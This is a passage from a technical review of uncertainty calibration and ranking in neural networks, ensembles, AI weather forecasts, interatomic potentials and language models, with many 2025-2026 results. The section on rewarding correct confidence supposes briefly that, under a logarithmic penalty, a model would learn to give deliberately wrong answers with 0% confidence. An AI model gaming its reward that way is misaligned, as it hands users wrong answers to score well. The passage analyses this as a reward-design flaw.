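Rabanser and Papernot reach a similar result through loss prediction, drawing on 2025 work by Gollakota and colleagues. Loss prediction trains a second model to predict whether the first model's answer is wrong. If the second model predicts this better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out some information about errors. The second model's advantage is the reduction in average squared error. In the photograph example, a model that states a 20% chance of error for every photograph has an average squared error of 0.16,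 while a second model that states 5% for day and 35% for night has 0.1375. The advantage is 0.0225, the square of the multicalibration error of 0.15. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a second model can have a substantial advantage if and only if the multicalibration error is substantial.

From this, Rabanser and Papernot derive a limit of √(2 × advantage) on the ranking error at every acceptance rate c. Their proof omits a division by c, and the limit can fail badly as a result. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every input, but is always right on 1% of inputs and right 80% of the time on the rest. The greatest possible advantage is 0.0004, so the limit would be 2.8 points. But a user who accepts only 1% of inputs gets 80.2% accuracy, when a perfect ranking would give 100%. The guarantee is weakest for users who accept only a few of the safest cases.

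The idea still works as a diagnostic. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict errors from a classifier's internal features and tracked how the network's advantage changed during the classifier's training. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly grew for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for plain softmax and temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car, only the ensemble kept the growth low. This matches the order of the gaps on CIFAR-100. However, the plots show only changes since the first round of training, so they would miss any advantage already present at the start.

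*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* calls stronger kinds of calibration "both difficult and useless" for tasks such as selective prediction. The photograph example shows that they can be useful, since correcting day and night separately turns a worthless ranking into an informative one. But they are difficult, because each group's accuracy has to be estimated from few cases. With twenty groups of 50 labelled cases each, the estimates would have standard errors of about 4 points at 90% accuracy, so separate corrections would put groups that differ by less than that in nearly random order. When Pernot scaled uncertainties by molecular mass instead of by stated uncertainty, the results were mostly worse. They were clearly better only with 80 groups, on the same molecules used to fit the factors.

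## How neural networks and ensembles get one right and the other wrong

Ordinary training does nothing to stop a neural network's confidence from rising, so the network usually needs recalibration. Ensembles tend to be overconfident too, mainly because their members make the same mistakes and so agree more than they should. Either problem can leave the ranking of inputs largely intact, so a single correction factor often removes much of the miscalibration. But some models get the scale right and still can't rank inputs by uncertainty, and both ranking and scale can fail together when the data change enough.

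### Training after every answer is right

A classifier normally learns by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels in its training data. With two classes, let d be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The loss on one example is

ln(1 + exp(−d)).

Once the network gets every training example right, every d is positive, so multiplying all the logits by any constant above 1 lowers the loss on every example. The loss never reaches zero, so further training keeps pushing the logits apart.

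Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by a gap d of 2 in favor of the correct class on every training example, which means 88% confidence and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018. On new data, suppose the network is just as confident but wrong 10% of the time. The same doubling then raises the average loss from 0.327 to 0.418. The average loss on the new data is lowest when the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, where confidence equals the accuracy of 90%. The training loss keeps falling beyond that gap because the network no longer makes any mistakes on the training data.

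With two classes, this inflation of the logits is temperature scaling in reverse, so it distorts the scale but doesn't change the ranking. In real training, the logits don't all grow by the same factor, so the ranking can change too. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tend to be more overconfident. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, suspect the same tendency in models of atomic forces.

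Regression networks that output a standard deviation s have a similar problem. For a single training example with error e, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when s equals |e|, so a network that fits its training data very closely learns values of s that are too small for new data. A network can also end up with large variances and poor predictions, because the gradient that corrects the prediction is proportional to e/s², and doubling s cuts it to a quarter. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, prevented this by adding the ordinary squared error of the energy to the loss.

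### Ensemble members that make the same mistake

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts the truth plus an error that all members share and an independent error of its own. Let b be the average square of the shared error, v the average square of the individual errors, and M the number of members. On average,

spread² = v

squared error of the ensemble mean = b + v/M.

The spread has the right size when b equals v, because the truth then differs from the members about as much as they differ from one another. But networks with the same architecture and training data often err in the same direction, which makes b larger than v. If b is 100 times v, the error is about ten times the spread. Adding members won't help, because it shrinks only v/M.

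Kahle and Zipoli trained eight networks on the same ten points of a curve that gives the energy of two atoms as a function of the distance between them. Outside the range of those points, the networks all deviated from the true curve in the same direction, which depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. At large distances, two common functions gave energies that were too low, and two others gave energies that were too high. Giving each neuron a randomly chosen function made the networks disagree more at large distances, where they had little data.

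The researchers then tested ensembles of eight models on forces in three materials, including configurations unlike the training data. For each material, they looked for the factor that would scale the spread to cover the errors.

| Material | Factor that covers 90% of errors | Factor that covers all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Water | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene | 1.4 | 8.2 |

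With normal errors and a correct standard deviation, the factor for 90% would be about 1.6, so only the benzene ensemble had roughly the right scale. It also used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't show whether the molecule or the architecture made the difference. Kahle and Zipoli advise calibrating each system and architecture separately. (They write that the cutoff on the spread must be far above the largest acceptable error, but it has to be far below it. To keep every aluminium error under 620 meV/Å, a user has to flag any spread above 10.)

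A single scaling factor wouldn't have been enough for aluminium, because the ranking was weak too. Errors rose with the spread on average, but picking the force components with the largest spread gave almost the same distribution of errors as picking at random. For water, picking by spread was clearly better than picking at random, but no factor could cover every error because some predictions had zero spread and were still wrong.

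One remedy is to build the ensemble from different pretrained models, as Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) do in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*. This may not remove errors in the training labels, which come from approximate quantum-mechanical calculations. If every member learns from the same approximation, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong about the real material. *Errors that matter* (2026) therefore trains members on several kinds of calculation and calibrates the ensemble against laboratory measurements, such as the spacing of atoms in crystals.

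### Averaging the members' distributions

When each member outputs a whole distribution instead of one number, someone has to decide how to combine them. The usual rule, linear pooling, averages the probabilities. The pooled variance is

average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

*Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) gives the example of two normal forecasts centred on 7 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Linear pooling produces a forecast with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging the quantiles instead (the two medians, the two 90th percentiles and so on) produces a normal forecast centred on 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

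Whether the extra width helps depends on how well calibrated the members are. Suppose the noise in the outcome has a variance of 3, and the members' means scatter independently around the best possible prediction with a variance of 1. Each member's squared error is then 4 on average, so a calibrated member predicts a variance of 4. Averaging the means of many members removes the scatter and reduces the squared error to 3. But the linear pool's variance is 4 + 1 = 5 and the quantile average's is 4, so an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident under either rule. If the members are overconfident and each predicts a variance of 2, the linear pool's variance is 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct, and the quantile average's is 2, which is too small.

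Schulz and colleagues compared linear pooling with four versions of quantile averaging on 12 datasets. They used three kinds of network and seven ways of building an ensemble, with 2 to 20 members in each ensemble. Three of the four versions of quantile averaging also fitted a shift, a scaling factor or both on held-out data.

On a set of 506 Boston house prices, ensemble members trained on resampled data were strongly overconfident for two of the three kinds of network. Linear pooling calibrated both, while quantile averaging corrected them only slightly. With Bayesian neural networks on Kin8nm, a set of 8,192 cases, linear pooling was underconfident for all three kinds of network, and quantile averaging was calibrated for two of them. Across all the datasets, linear pooling usually came first or last of the five methods on CRPS. It tended to do best when the members' 90% intervals covered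 too few outcomes. An ensemble of eight already achieved about 90% of the possible improvement.

A practitioner can choose between these rules without noticing. If the networks output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, averaging those outputs is equivalent to averaging quantiles. If they output probabilities for bins or classes, averaging the outputs is linear pooling. Suppose two calibrated classifiers draw on independent evidence about a question that is fifty-fifty beforehand, and each gives "yes" an 80% chance. Each classifier's odds are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Averaging the probabilities gives only 80%. Members of a real ensemble share most of their evidence, so the average is still too low, but by less.

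Quantile averaging discards disagreement between the members' central predictions. Two members centred on 7 and 10 get the same pooled width as two that agree on 8.5. This drawback may not show up in tests on familiar data, but the disagreement may be the only sign that an input is unlike the training data. For ranking, it makes sense to keep the variance of the members' means as a separate number, even when quantile averaging gives the better-calibrated forecast.

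### Networks that output epistemic uncertainty directly

Ensembles are expensive, so some researchers train one network to output its epistemic uncertainty. Evidential regression, which *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* compares with ensembles, outputs four numbers for each input: a prediction γ and three parameters ν, α and β. They give

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

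The training data contain outcomes but no measurements of epistemic uncertainty. For a given γ and α, the likelihood of an outcome depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. When α = 3, setting ν = 1 and β = 3 makes that quantity 6, and the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 1.5. Setting ν = 9 and β = 5.4 also makes it 6, but the variances are 2.7 and 0.3. The two settings make the same forecast and so fit any data equally well, though the first has five times as much epistemic uncertainty. The loss also includes a regularization term, chosen by the developer, that favours some settings over others, so the scale of the epistemic part depends on that choice.

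Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2022 that the losses proposed for networks that predict a distribution over probability distributions do not reward the networks for representing epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

The ranking has no guarantee either, because the same freedom exists separately at every input, but it can still be useful in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, a review, describes a comparison by Gruich and colleagues of three methods for predicting how strongly molecules stick to catalysts. Evidential regression gave particularly trustworthy uncertainties after the researchers rescaled them by a single number, as one would expect if the relative values were good and only their overall scale was arbitrary.

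### The right scale with no ranking

Assuming the same variance everywhere, as Model B does, easily produces the opposite failure, in which the scale is calibrated but the uncertainties don't rank the predictions. In weather forecasting, the standard example is climatology, the historical distribution for a place and date. Its probabilities are calibrated if the climate is stable, but it gives the same uncertainty for every 5 December at that place.

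Recalibrating a weak estimator gives almost the same result. Suppose half the inputs have an error variance of 1 and half have 9, and a score sorts them into the correct half only 60% of the time. The recalibrated variance is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 for inputs sorted into the high-variance half and 4.2 for the rest. Both values are calibrated, but the corresponding standard deviations differ by a factor of only 1.2, while the true ones differ by a factor of 3. The less informative a score is about the error, the closer recalibration brings it to a constant.

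Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, found something close to this in short-range rain forecasts for Belgium. They tested LDCast, a generative neural network, and STEPS, an older statistical method, on 20 rain events with 50 members each. For features larger than 5 km, the ratio of ensemble variance to squared error was close to 1 for both. The researchers then asked whether the members differed from their average in the places where the average was wrong. Both methods did little better than artificial ensembles that had the right statistical properties but no information about where the errors were. A forecaster could trust the overall amount of uncertainty, but the ensemble would hardly help locate the error on the map. (LDCast had not trained on Belgian data, so a retrained version might do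 better.)

### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have long checked both properties on the same ensemble. For scale, they compare the spread with the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a study of networks that imitate physical simulations, gives the version for K members:

spread–skill ratio = √((K + 1)/K) × spread / error.

The square root accounts for the noise in a mean of only K members. A ratio below 1 usually means that the ensemble is too narrow. Model A has a ratio of 0.5, while Model B has the ideal ratio of 1 even though it is uninformative.

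To check relative uncertainty, forecasters test whether the error is larger on days when the spread is larger, for example by fitting a line to the squared error against the ensemble variance. A perfect ensemble with unlimited members has a slope of 1, but *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows that small ensembles flatten the line even when the model is perfect, because a few members estimate the variance poorly. If the true variance is 1 on half the days and 3 on the others, the expected slope is only 0.5 with 11 members and 0.83 with 51. The paper also tested long-range forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, and found that only about 15% of the area had slopes significantly different from what ensemble size alone would produce. A flat slope is therefore weak evidence that a small ensemble ranks uncertainty badly.

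Recent AI ensembles forecast weather over widely different areas and time spans. *HRRRCast* (2025) makes regional forecasts, and *FourCastNet 3* (2025) makes global ones. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) is also global but estimates the atmosphere's starting state itself. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) predicts rain a short time ahead.

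| System | Ratio of spread to error |
|---|---|
| *HRRRCast* | 0.6 on average |
| *FourCastNet 3* | Near 1 overall: above 1 at first, below 1 from 24 to 200 hours |
| *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* | 0.43 to 0.68 at the start, 0.91 to 1.10 after a day, 0.92 to 0.97 on average over days 1 to 10 |
| *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* | About 0.43 at every lead time |

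The rain model looks like a real-world Model A. Its spread and its error both grow steadily with lead time, so multiplying the spread by about 2.3 would fix the scale at every lead time. Ranking short lead times as more certain than long ones is a modest achievement, though, because forecasts usually get worse further ahead. The published ratios don't show whether, at the same lead time, the spread is larger for storms that are harder to forecast.

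A common reason for too little spread is that all members start from the same estimate of the current weather. *HealDA* (2026) shows this effect with starting estimates produced by machine learning. Forecasts from these estimates had larger ensemble errors than forecasts from a standard reconstruction of the weather, but practically the same spread, because the forecasting model had no information that its starting point was worse. Training on squared error can also reduce spread. When rain may fall in either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is light rain in both, so members trained this way produce smooth, similar forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes this weakness in early machine-learning models and says that newer ones avoid it by training on probabilistic scores.

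Intervals can have the wrong width even when the ratio is good. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. The intervals were mostly too narrow, though NeuralGCM's rain intervals were too wide at some levels. Coverage also varied by region. For example, GenCast's temperature intervals had better coverage over the ocean than over land.

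For all three models, coverage was worse when the outcome was extreme (above the 95th percentile for that place and date). Part of that drop is unavoidable, because selecting cases by their outcome makes any imperfect forecaster look overconfident. For example, climatology's 90% interval ends at the 95th percentile, so it misses every such outcome even though its overall coverage is correct. A fairer test would select the days on which the model predicted an extreme.

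Neither the ratio nor the slope shows whether errors in different places are correlated. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) trained a model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The forecasts were skilful at each gauge, but the predicted correlations between gauges were worse than those from randomly drawn historical weeks. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the problem persisted with more training data. Someone planning for simultaneous floods in several cities would need those correlations, just as the hospital planner did for admissions.

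### What survives a change in the data

In the best-known early study of this question, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested many methods on image, text and advertising data that they altered by increasing amounts. Calibration got worse for every method as the data moved away from the training set. Temperature scaling worked well on the original data but much worse under larger changes. Deep ensembles performed best overall.

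Those results concern scale more than order. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tracked both scale and order as they moved a model gradually away from its training data. They trained networks on carbon in the form of diamond, graphite and graphene, and built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each.

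On familiar configurations, ensembles trained on resampled data had the strongest correlation between spread and error, but their spread was often too small, particularly for forces. This is probably because the training set contained sequences of nearly identical snapshots, so resampling changed little. Dropout ensembles had a weaker correlation, but their average spread matched or exceeded the average error. The researchers suggest preferring dropout for this reason. But someone with held-out labels may do better with the resampled ensemble, because they can multiply its spread by a constant to correct the scale, and rescaling wouldn't improve dropout's correlation.

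The researchers then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10%, or up to 20% for graphite and graphene. As the crystals became less like the training data, the ensemble's spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. With further deformation, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. Moderate deformation therefore made the scale less accurate but left the ranking mostly right, while large deformation made both less accurate. All four kinds of ensemble behaved this way. SchNet, a more modern architecture, was also overconfident, and its spread sometimes levelled off.

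The activation function may be part of the explanation. These networks used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large inputs. Far enough from the data, each member's output becomes nearly constant, so the differences between members stop growing even if the true value keeps changing. But Kurniawan and colleagues found that the activations were also saturated near the training data, where the model worked well, so saturation can't fully explain the problem. Raising the dropout rate widened the spread, but at 80% the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

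Whether a ranking is useful can also depend on its purpose. In *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025) trained 25 networks on sodium at 2,000 K and tested them at 300 K. The networks' predictions were less spread out on the unfamiliar cold data than on the familiar hot data, which the researchers count as a dramatic failure to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the spread ranked the absolute errors correctly, because forces are weaker at low temperatures and the errors were smaller too. To detect unfamiliar data, the researchers divided the spread by the typical size of the predicted forces. The original spread is the better measure for a user who wants to avoid large absolute errors.

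Corrections that depend on the input can repair some of the ranking. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) fits a correction that depends on each atom's surroundings. For MACE-MP-0, a large pretrained model, they report order-of-magnitude improvements in the correlation between uncertainty and error. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain implies that the uncorrected one was at most 0.1. In those cases the original uncertainty barely ranked the errors, and rescaling it would have achieved little.

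Weather forecasters soon learn what happened, so Asch and colleagues use each outcome to adjust later intervals. In the simplest version of their method for 90% intervals, each miss widens later intervals by 0.9 of a small step, and each hit narrows them by 0.1 of a step. The width therefore settles where about one outcome in ten falls outside, even if the weather or the model's skill drifts. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days, but the CRPS hardly changed and coverage of extreme rain improved only marginally.

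Users cannot run that correction while simulating a new material, because each true force requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. They see only the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and a low spread can mean either that the input resembles the training data or that all the members are extrapolating in the same way.

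## How well language models spot wrong answers and state correct percentages

A language model can produce several confidence scores for the same answer, and the score that best separates right answers from wrong ones is often not the one with the most accurate percentages. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the better scores are moderately good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their percentages are less reliable, because a correction that works for one task can be wrong for another.

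### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the chance that the model writes those exact words, which differs from the chance that they are true. If a model is almost sure of the capital of France but might write either "Paris" or "It is Paris", neither wording gets a probability near 100%. This problem mostly disappears when the answer is a single multiple-choice letter. Even so, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cautions that ECE treats a token score as a probability of being correct, which it may not be.

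Users can also ask the model to state, as a percentage, the probability that its answer is correct. This number has a natural scale but may contain little information. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence tracked its accuracy on one task, with a Spearman correlation of 0.55. On another task, with twelve factual questions, the model stated 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other.

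Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one. If p(m) is the probability of meaning m,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) ln p(m).

The entropy of ten sampled answers is 0 if they are all identical, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if they are all different. These values can rank answers but are not probabilities. The share of samples that agree measures consistency rather than the probability of being correct, so a model that repeats the same misconception ten times gets 100%. The share is also coarse, since with five samples the most common answer can only have 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore judges both agreement and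 stated percentages by AUROC.

Finally, developers can train a second model on labelled answers to predict whether the first model is right. The second model outputs a probability of correctness, at least for questions like those it trained on.

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could give well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions. But GPT-4's later training on human feedback made its answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in this training give confident answers higher scores.

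### Good percentages with a poor ranking, and the reverse

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not be sure of every answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, brought accuracy to 63%. The model's stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it gave no information about which answers were wrong. Its ECE was 0.37, equal to the error rate, as it is when a model states 100% for every answer. The token probabilities of the same answers had almost the same ECE, 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, so they still gave information about which answers were wrong.

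The opposite mismatch appears in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about degraded images. One model's stated confidence had an excellent ECE of 0.011, but its AUROC of 0.56 was barely above chance. According to the paper, this is because the stated confidence stayed near 90%, about the share of answers that were right. An internal confidence signal had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers.

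In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 347,496 answers from six open-weight reasoning models. They trained correctness predictors on ten datasets and tested them on six others covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

| Task | Confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
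| HotpotQA | Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA | Stated, after training that rewards correct confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Separate trained predictor | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Stated, after training that rewards correct confidence | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Degraded images | Stated | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| Degraded images | Internal signal | 0.95 | 0.053 |
| Six reasoning datasets | Predictor that reads the text | 0.672 | 0.160 |
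| Six reasoning datasets | The same, with the structure of the reasoning added | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Six reasoning datasets | Stated | 0.603 | 0.279 |

In the results of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the best-calibrated predictor was also practically the best at ranking. Its AUROC was only 0.002 below the top score, a gap far smaller than the variation between models. They describe a "persistent trade-off" between ranking and calibration because different predictors came first on each. Stated confidence was the worst calibrated and among the worst at ranking. More importantly, no predictor ranked answers well on datasets it had not trained on.

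ECE can also miss real differences between scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and an internal signal. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, with no reliable difference between best and worst. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (The scores came from partly different questions, so some of that gap may come from the questions.)

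How well stated percentages are calibrated depends on the difficulty of the test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-choice test on which the models got 16% to 29% right, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for stated confidence than for token probability. On easier tests, either could have the lower error.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is harder to interpret than calibration and less useful for deployment. That is reasonable for someone reading a single answer, who needs to know what "80%" means, but less convincing for someone trying to remove errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations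 of model and task. In its example, a well-calibrated model has to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the same cut at an AUROC of 0.79 means discarding about 70% of the correct answers. Better calibration would let the user see this loss but would not reduce it.

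### Recent commercial models

In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer (*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, 2026). AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer or larger models did not always have a higher AUROC. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649, while OpenAI's two open-weight models reached about 0.80.

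A model's confidence can be useless in some subjects even when its overall AUROC is above chance (0.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, and 0.485 on natural science. Across all models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied subjects. But most subject-by-subject results for single models were unreliable, because accurate models make few errors in each subject.

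How a model is asked to express confidence also affects its AUROC. Twenty of the models took a second test, in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROC on it did not correlate with their AUROC for stated percentages. Processing errors can affect AUROC as much as the choice of model does. In the first version of the study, software filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's answers because it could not find a number. Removing those answers raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800.

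A model's AUROC can improve because it makes fewer confident mistakes or because it becomes less confident in the mistakes it still makes. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident mistakes, but was nearly as confident as the older model in those that remained. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's, but was on average 8 points less confident in the rest. Lower confidence in the remaining mistakes is more useful for catching errors on new questions.

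ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated percentages of 15 models on 200 private questions, 50 of which were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

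The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. The percentages it gave lowered that score by 0.040. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, so the same constant strategy would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's percentages lowered that by 0.103. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, but the volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini's.

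AUROC also gets harder to measure as models improve. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano both got 94.4% of 108 answers right, so their AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.873 depend on six errors each. A model that makes no errors has no AUROC, but its confidence scale can still be wrong, because any average confidence below 100% is too low.

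### What rank-calibration asks of a score

Ordinary calibration cannot be checked for semantic entropy, which is not a probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, proposed rank-calibration, which asks only that answers with higher uncertainty be worse on average. Let U be the uncertainty, A the quality of the answer, and r(u) the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. The score is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

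P(U ≤ u) = P(r(U) ≥ r(u)).

An answer at the edge of the least uncertain tenth should also be at the edge of the best tenth by expected quality. The rank-calibration error is the average absolute difference between an answer's percentile rank by certainty and its percentile rank by expected quality.

Unlike ordinary calibration, rank calibration doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. When each answer is either right or wrong, a strictly monotone map can turn any rank-calibrated score into a calibrated probability.

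Unlike rank-calibration, AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a score divides answers into two equal groups, with 71% accuracy in the less uncertain group and 69% in the other. Its rank-calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.51. Another score divides answers into three equal groups, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 70% from least to most uncertain. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.61, but its rank-calibration error is 0.22 because the last two groups are in the wrong order.

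Rank-calibration also works with graded measures of quality, such as how closely an answer matches a reference text. AUROC requires a cutoff between right and wrong, and the choice of cutoff can change the result. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA's quiz questions, token likelihood looked worse than the other scores when the cutoff was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8.

No uncertainty score was always best. For Llama-2-chat, token likelihood had a lower error than semantic entropy on SQuAD, a reading test (0.053 versus 0.210), but a higher error on Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches (0.211 versus 0.069).

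A constant score satisfies the definition trivially and gets a perfect error of zero, a flaw that matters for language models. Adding tiny random differences to that score raises the error to 0.5. The researchers' estimator instead gives about 0.5 for the constant score and about a third for the one with random differences, because it splits the answers into equal bins whose accuracies differ by chance.

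No strictly monotone map can improve rank-calibration, but isotonic regression can, because it can merge groups. In the example with three groups, it would combine the last two at 65% and reduce the error to zero. Huang and colleagues, however, write that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can improve rank-calibration. They used histogram binning instead, which cut the error of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.059 to 0.026.

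### Rewarding correct confidence in training

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, adds a penalty for wrong confidence to the usual reward. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

reward = a − (q − a)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a probability q equal to p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

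Some proper scoring rules don't work here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19, even when the model correctly states 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would learn to give that instead.

On HotpotQA, RLCR improved both the ranking and the scale of the model's stated confidence. It raised AUROC from the untrained model's 0.54 to 0.69 and cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.03, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. But token probabilities, which the model already produces, ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better, and a strictly increasing correction could fix their scale without changing the ranking. RLCR's advantage is clearer on six other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities. Its ECE there was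 still 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training.

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Later methods changed when the model states its confidence and what the training compares it with. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested simplified versions of several on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. COREA compares the confidence with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and DCPO compares it with a mixture of that rate and the result of the single attempt. CoCA has the model state its confidence before it answers. CALIBER's own method has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning, and compares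 the first with the success rate and the second with the result of that attempt. All the models were trained on mathematics, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, was unfamiliar to them.

| Training (AUROC / ECE) | 7B, mathematics | 30B, mathematics | 7B, GPQA | 30B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 / 0.208 | 0.609 / 0.137 | 0.584 / 0.419 | 0.626 / 0.248 |
| Correctness only | 0.502 / 0.211 | 0.528 / 0.162 | 0.503 / 0.609 | 0.503 / 0.400 |
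| RLCR | 0.753 / 0.092 | 0.807 / 0.029 | 0.601 / 0.149 | 0.618 / 0.130 |
| COREA | 0.793 / 0.079 | 0.787 / 0.039 | 0.622 / 0.218 | 0.733 / 0.090 |
| CoCA | 0.681 / 0.070 | 0.508 / 0.023 | 0.553 / 0.387 | 0.571 / 0.190 |
| DCPO | 0.780 / 0.059 | 0.811 / 0.027 | 0.599 / 0.127 | 0.697 / 0.100 |
| CALIBER | 0.806 / 0.028 | 0.797 / 0.022 | 0.585 / 0.093 | 0.731 / 0.025 |

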